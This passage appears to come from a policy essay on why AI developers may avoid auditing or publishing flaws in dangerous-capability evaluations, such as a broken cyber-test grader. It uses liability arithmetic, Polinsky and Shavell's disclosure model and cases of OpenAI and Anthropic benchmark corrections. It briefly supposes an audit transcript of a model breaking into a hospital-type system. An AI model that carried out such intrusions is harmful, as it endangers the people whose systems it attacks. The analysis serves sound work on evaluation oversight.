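Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse in AI than elsewhere. A company that investigates its risks can show the jury how careful it was. But plaintiffs can also use its records to help prove that its product caused the injury and that it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of other dangerous products face the same difficulty, but regulators often push them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable pressure on AI developers. He thinks it would be unwise to expect them to be much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he doesn't assume that they act purely out of self-interest.

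Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve this only partly, at most. A developer that has to pay anyway gains nothing by pleading ignorance, but the hospital would still have to prove that the model caused the attack. If its chance of doing so is 30%, not looking costs the developer 3, and auditing still costs 4. The threshold is still 0.4, but it now applies to the evidence that the model caused the attack.

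The audit could then raise the hospital's chance of proving causation. Suppose the auditors save a transcript in which the model breaks into a copy of the kind of system the hospital uses. Under strict liability, that transcript may complete the hospital's case. Under negligence, the developer can still argue that it responded carefully to what it learned. But evidence of fault matters more under negligence, because the hospital can't win without it. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that each system discourages investigation more than the other in one respect, and that any liability to pay compensation will tend to discourage it.

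Evidence of fault would still matter under strict liability, because it supports punitive damages and encourages juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish such awards, but Ramakrishnan considers that a serious drawback, since compensation alone may be too small to make companies careful.

He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures somebody and hadn't periodically hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. The last row of the table gives an example with extra damages of 10, where not looking costs 15q and auditing pays once q exceeds 0.27. This is a better incentive than raising the damages for every flaw, because a developer can avoid the extra payment by hiring the experts. At that level, auditing still wouldn't pay for flaws that an injured person has less than about a one-in-four chance of proving.

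For catastrophic harms, Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of making directors and officers personally liable if the company hadn't employed such experts. Insurance might weaken the effect of that liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a study that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors, meaning board members who don't work for the company, had to pay out of their own pockets. A legislature that wanted directors to worry about untested models would have to decide whether to let insurers cover this liability.

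Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the incentive to avoid bad news, so he wants supervisors who can check developers' investigations before anyone is injured. The arithmetic supports his view for flaws that are hard to prove afterwards, but ordinary negligence law already gives a developer good reason to look for a broken grader.

### When publishing pays

Suppose the developer has now found and repaired the broken grader. If it publishes the flaw, people injured before the repair may learn that the model's cyber score was wrong, which adds, say, 5 to its expected liability. Publishing also forces rivals that use the test to pay for repairs and perhaps delay their next models, which might be worth 1 to the developer in extra sales. Customers and regulators may trust the developer more, which might be worth 3. Publishing then brings in 4 and costs 5, so the developer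 keeps quiet.

A developer's incentive to publish a flaw depends partly on how much it relied on the test. A developer that released several models on the strength of the test has more to lose, especially if it also published their weights and can't add safeguards. One that barely used the test loses little by exposing the flaw, and gains more if its rivals relied on the test heavily. Its motive may be self-interested, but the finding can still be correct.

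The chance that someone else will find the flaw can matter more than either. If an outsider publishes first, the developer gets the extra liability anyway, its rivals still have to make repairs, and it earns no trust. On these figures, a developer that kept quiet then loses 5 − 1 = 4, while one that publishes loses 1 for certain. The developer should therefore publish if it thinks the chance of an outsider publishing first is more than one in four. This gives developers more reason to disclose flaws in public tests, which many people can inspect, than in private ones. A safe harbour that cut the extra liability from 5 to below 4 would make publishing worthwhile even for a private test.

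These calculations leave out the main benefit. Every rival that repairs the flaw spends 6 and saves potential victims 20, but the company that found it receives none of that gain. Hemel (2016) similarly argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that a whole industry may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single company or customer has enough reason to find out whether it is worthwhile. Hemel offers this as a reason for courts to look beyond industry custom, but it is also a reason not to rely on developers alone to find flaws in the tests they share.

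### Forcing companies to publish

The law could require developers to publish every serious flaw they find. In the example, publication costs the developer a net 1 whenever there is a flaw, so auditing now costs 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5, and the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.45. That is a small increase in exchange for much wider repair. But if the extra liability from past releases were 15 instead of 5, auditing would cost 9.5, and the developer would audit only if it were almost certain to lose in court without an audit.

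*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this trade-off in a model of companies and their customers. Each company can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do. If disclosure is voluntary, it announces good results and hides bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silent companies, but only moderately, since some of them never tested their products.

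An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all products do an average of 2 units of harm and half do 10, and customers value the product at anything from 0 to 20. If production costs nothing and customers expect harm h, the company's best profit is

(20 − h)² / 4.

The company earns 81 when customers expect 2, 49 when they expect the average of 6, and 25 when they expect 10. If it must publish its test result, it earns 81 or 25, an average of 53. It would earn 49 without testing, so the test is worth only 4 to it.

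Now suppose companies can keep quiet and 40 out of 100 test. Twenty of them get bad results and hide them among the 60 that didn't test. The average harm among these 80 silent companies is 7, so each earns about 42. A company that tests earns 81 if the result is good and 42 if it is bad, so the test is worth about 19 to it, nearly five times as much as before. If the test costs 5, companies will run it only if they are free to hide a bad result.

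Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives customers all the results companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads companies to get more results. The same holds under negligence in their model, because companies take the care the law requires and so don't pay for the harm. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because customers know they will receive compensation and don't need to worry about the risk.

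Polinsky and Shavell's argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for evaluation flaws than it first appears. In their model, additional testing helps customers because they learn of more good results. Bad results stay hidden, but when a cyber test is broken, the bad result is the one other developers need. They also assume, for simplicity, that each company makes a different product, so one company's discovery reveals nothing about another's. That assumption doesn't hold when five developers share a test. And the people harmed in their model are customers, who can refuse to buy, whereas the hospital never chose the criminal's AI model.

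The model also leaves out a benefit of private searching. Its companies choose their level of care before they learn how harmful the product is, so a hidden bad result never leads to a safer product. An AI developer that finds a broken grader can repair it without telling anyone, which protects people from its own AI. If compulsory publication stopped that developer from looking, the public would also lose this protection.

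A legislature can reduce the conflict by requiring developers to look for flaws as well as publish them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators know too little to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A rule on AI evaluations could reasonably require developers to have people read a sample of rejected answers, but it would do little to uncover a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to cover in the rule.

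Another option is to make developers disclose which tests they have audited, even if they needn't publish all the findings. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can hide bad news only because customers can't distinguish it from a company that never looked. If a developer has to disclose that it audited its cyber test in March but publishes no result, customers and regulators will suspect that it found a flaw.

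### Repair after publication

Publication gives rivals a stronger reason to repair a flaw. Before publication, there may be only a small chance that somebody can prove a rival should have found the flaw, but afterwards the proof is available online. If that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected cost of leaving a known flaw in place rises from 4 to 18, and a repair that costs 6 becomes the cheaper choice.

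The federal catalogue of exploited software flaws offers some support, since agencies fixed listed flaws faster than unlisted ones. But publicity alone can't explain the difference, because agencies were ordered to fix the listed flaws, attackers were already using them, and most unlisted flaws are public too.

The comparison is therefore better evidence for deadlines than for disclosure. Anthropic continued to report a score on a coding benchmark for months after OpenAI's audit, which supports the same conclusion because publicity without an obligation didn't produce a quick change. But that case carried little legal liability, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would respond if a faulty cyber test exposed it to a $2 million loss.

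### People with no product to protect

An academic who audits the test has no past releases to defend and no repair to pay for. She gains professionally by publishing, so a developer's legal reasons for staying silent hardly affect her. A duty on developers may make her work more attractive, because companies would have to respond to it.

Outside researchers have biased incentives too. A paper showing that a famous benchmark is broken will attract readers, while one showing that an obscure test works properly may not get published, so researchers will tend to examine well-known public tests and may overstate what they find. Flaws could matter most in private tests for dangerous abilities, but those tests are the hardest for outsiders to obtain. Outside research can therefore replace some of the searching that liability discourages, but not the searching that requires developers' own records.

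A strong duty also gives developers a reason to attack her paper. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and invest in discrediting public research that suggests they are doing harm. Suppose a rebuttal costs 3 and would reduce a developer's chance of losing in court to one in ten. The rebuttal and the remaining expected liability together cost 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5, which is less than the cost of the repair. If five developers split the cost of the rebuttal, each pays 0.6.

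A duty that begins when a finding gains general acceptance is especially vulnerable to this, because a rebuttal can delay the duty for every developer. A duty to check the finding as soon as it is published is harder to postpone. Many rebuttals will be honest and some will be right, so a court can't treat disagreement as bad faith. It can ask whether the developer tried to reproduce the flaw before disputing it and whether the developer published the results.

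### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers do publish flaws in tests they have used. OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks that it had recommended, and Anthropic has reported dropping faulty tasks and correcting wrong reference answers. The developers risked little by publishing, because the coding tests were public, rivals used them too, outsiders were already criticising them, and a wrong score was unlikely to have injured anyone. They may have published because the risk was low, or simply because the researchers wanted accurate tests.

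Anthropic's warning that a manipulation test appeared saturated is better evidence of candour, because that test concerned a dangerous ability. But Anthropic gave the warning when it reported the new model's results, so the warning revealed no earlier mistake and helps show that the company took care. A company would take the most legal risk by announcing that a broken test had led it to release an earlier model without needed safeguards. None of these examples is close to such an admission. The lack of such admissions proves little, since a developer may have had no such mistake to announce.

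The disclosures that followed the attack on Hugging Face are harder to interpret. If California is right that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, the company was selective about what it published, but we can't tell why from the numbers. It might have been worried about lawsuits, security or its reputation, or it might still have been investigating.

A company and its staff can also have different incentives. A company may have good reasons to restrict who can share security details or customers' data, but it can misuse those restrictions to keep embarrassing findings private. A researcher who finds a broken test may want to tell an evaluator even when publication would cost her employer money, but she may fear losing her job. If she can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, she may stay silent about a flaw that her employer would have been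 willing to disclose. A developer can reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its staff may tell the evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases.
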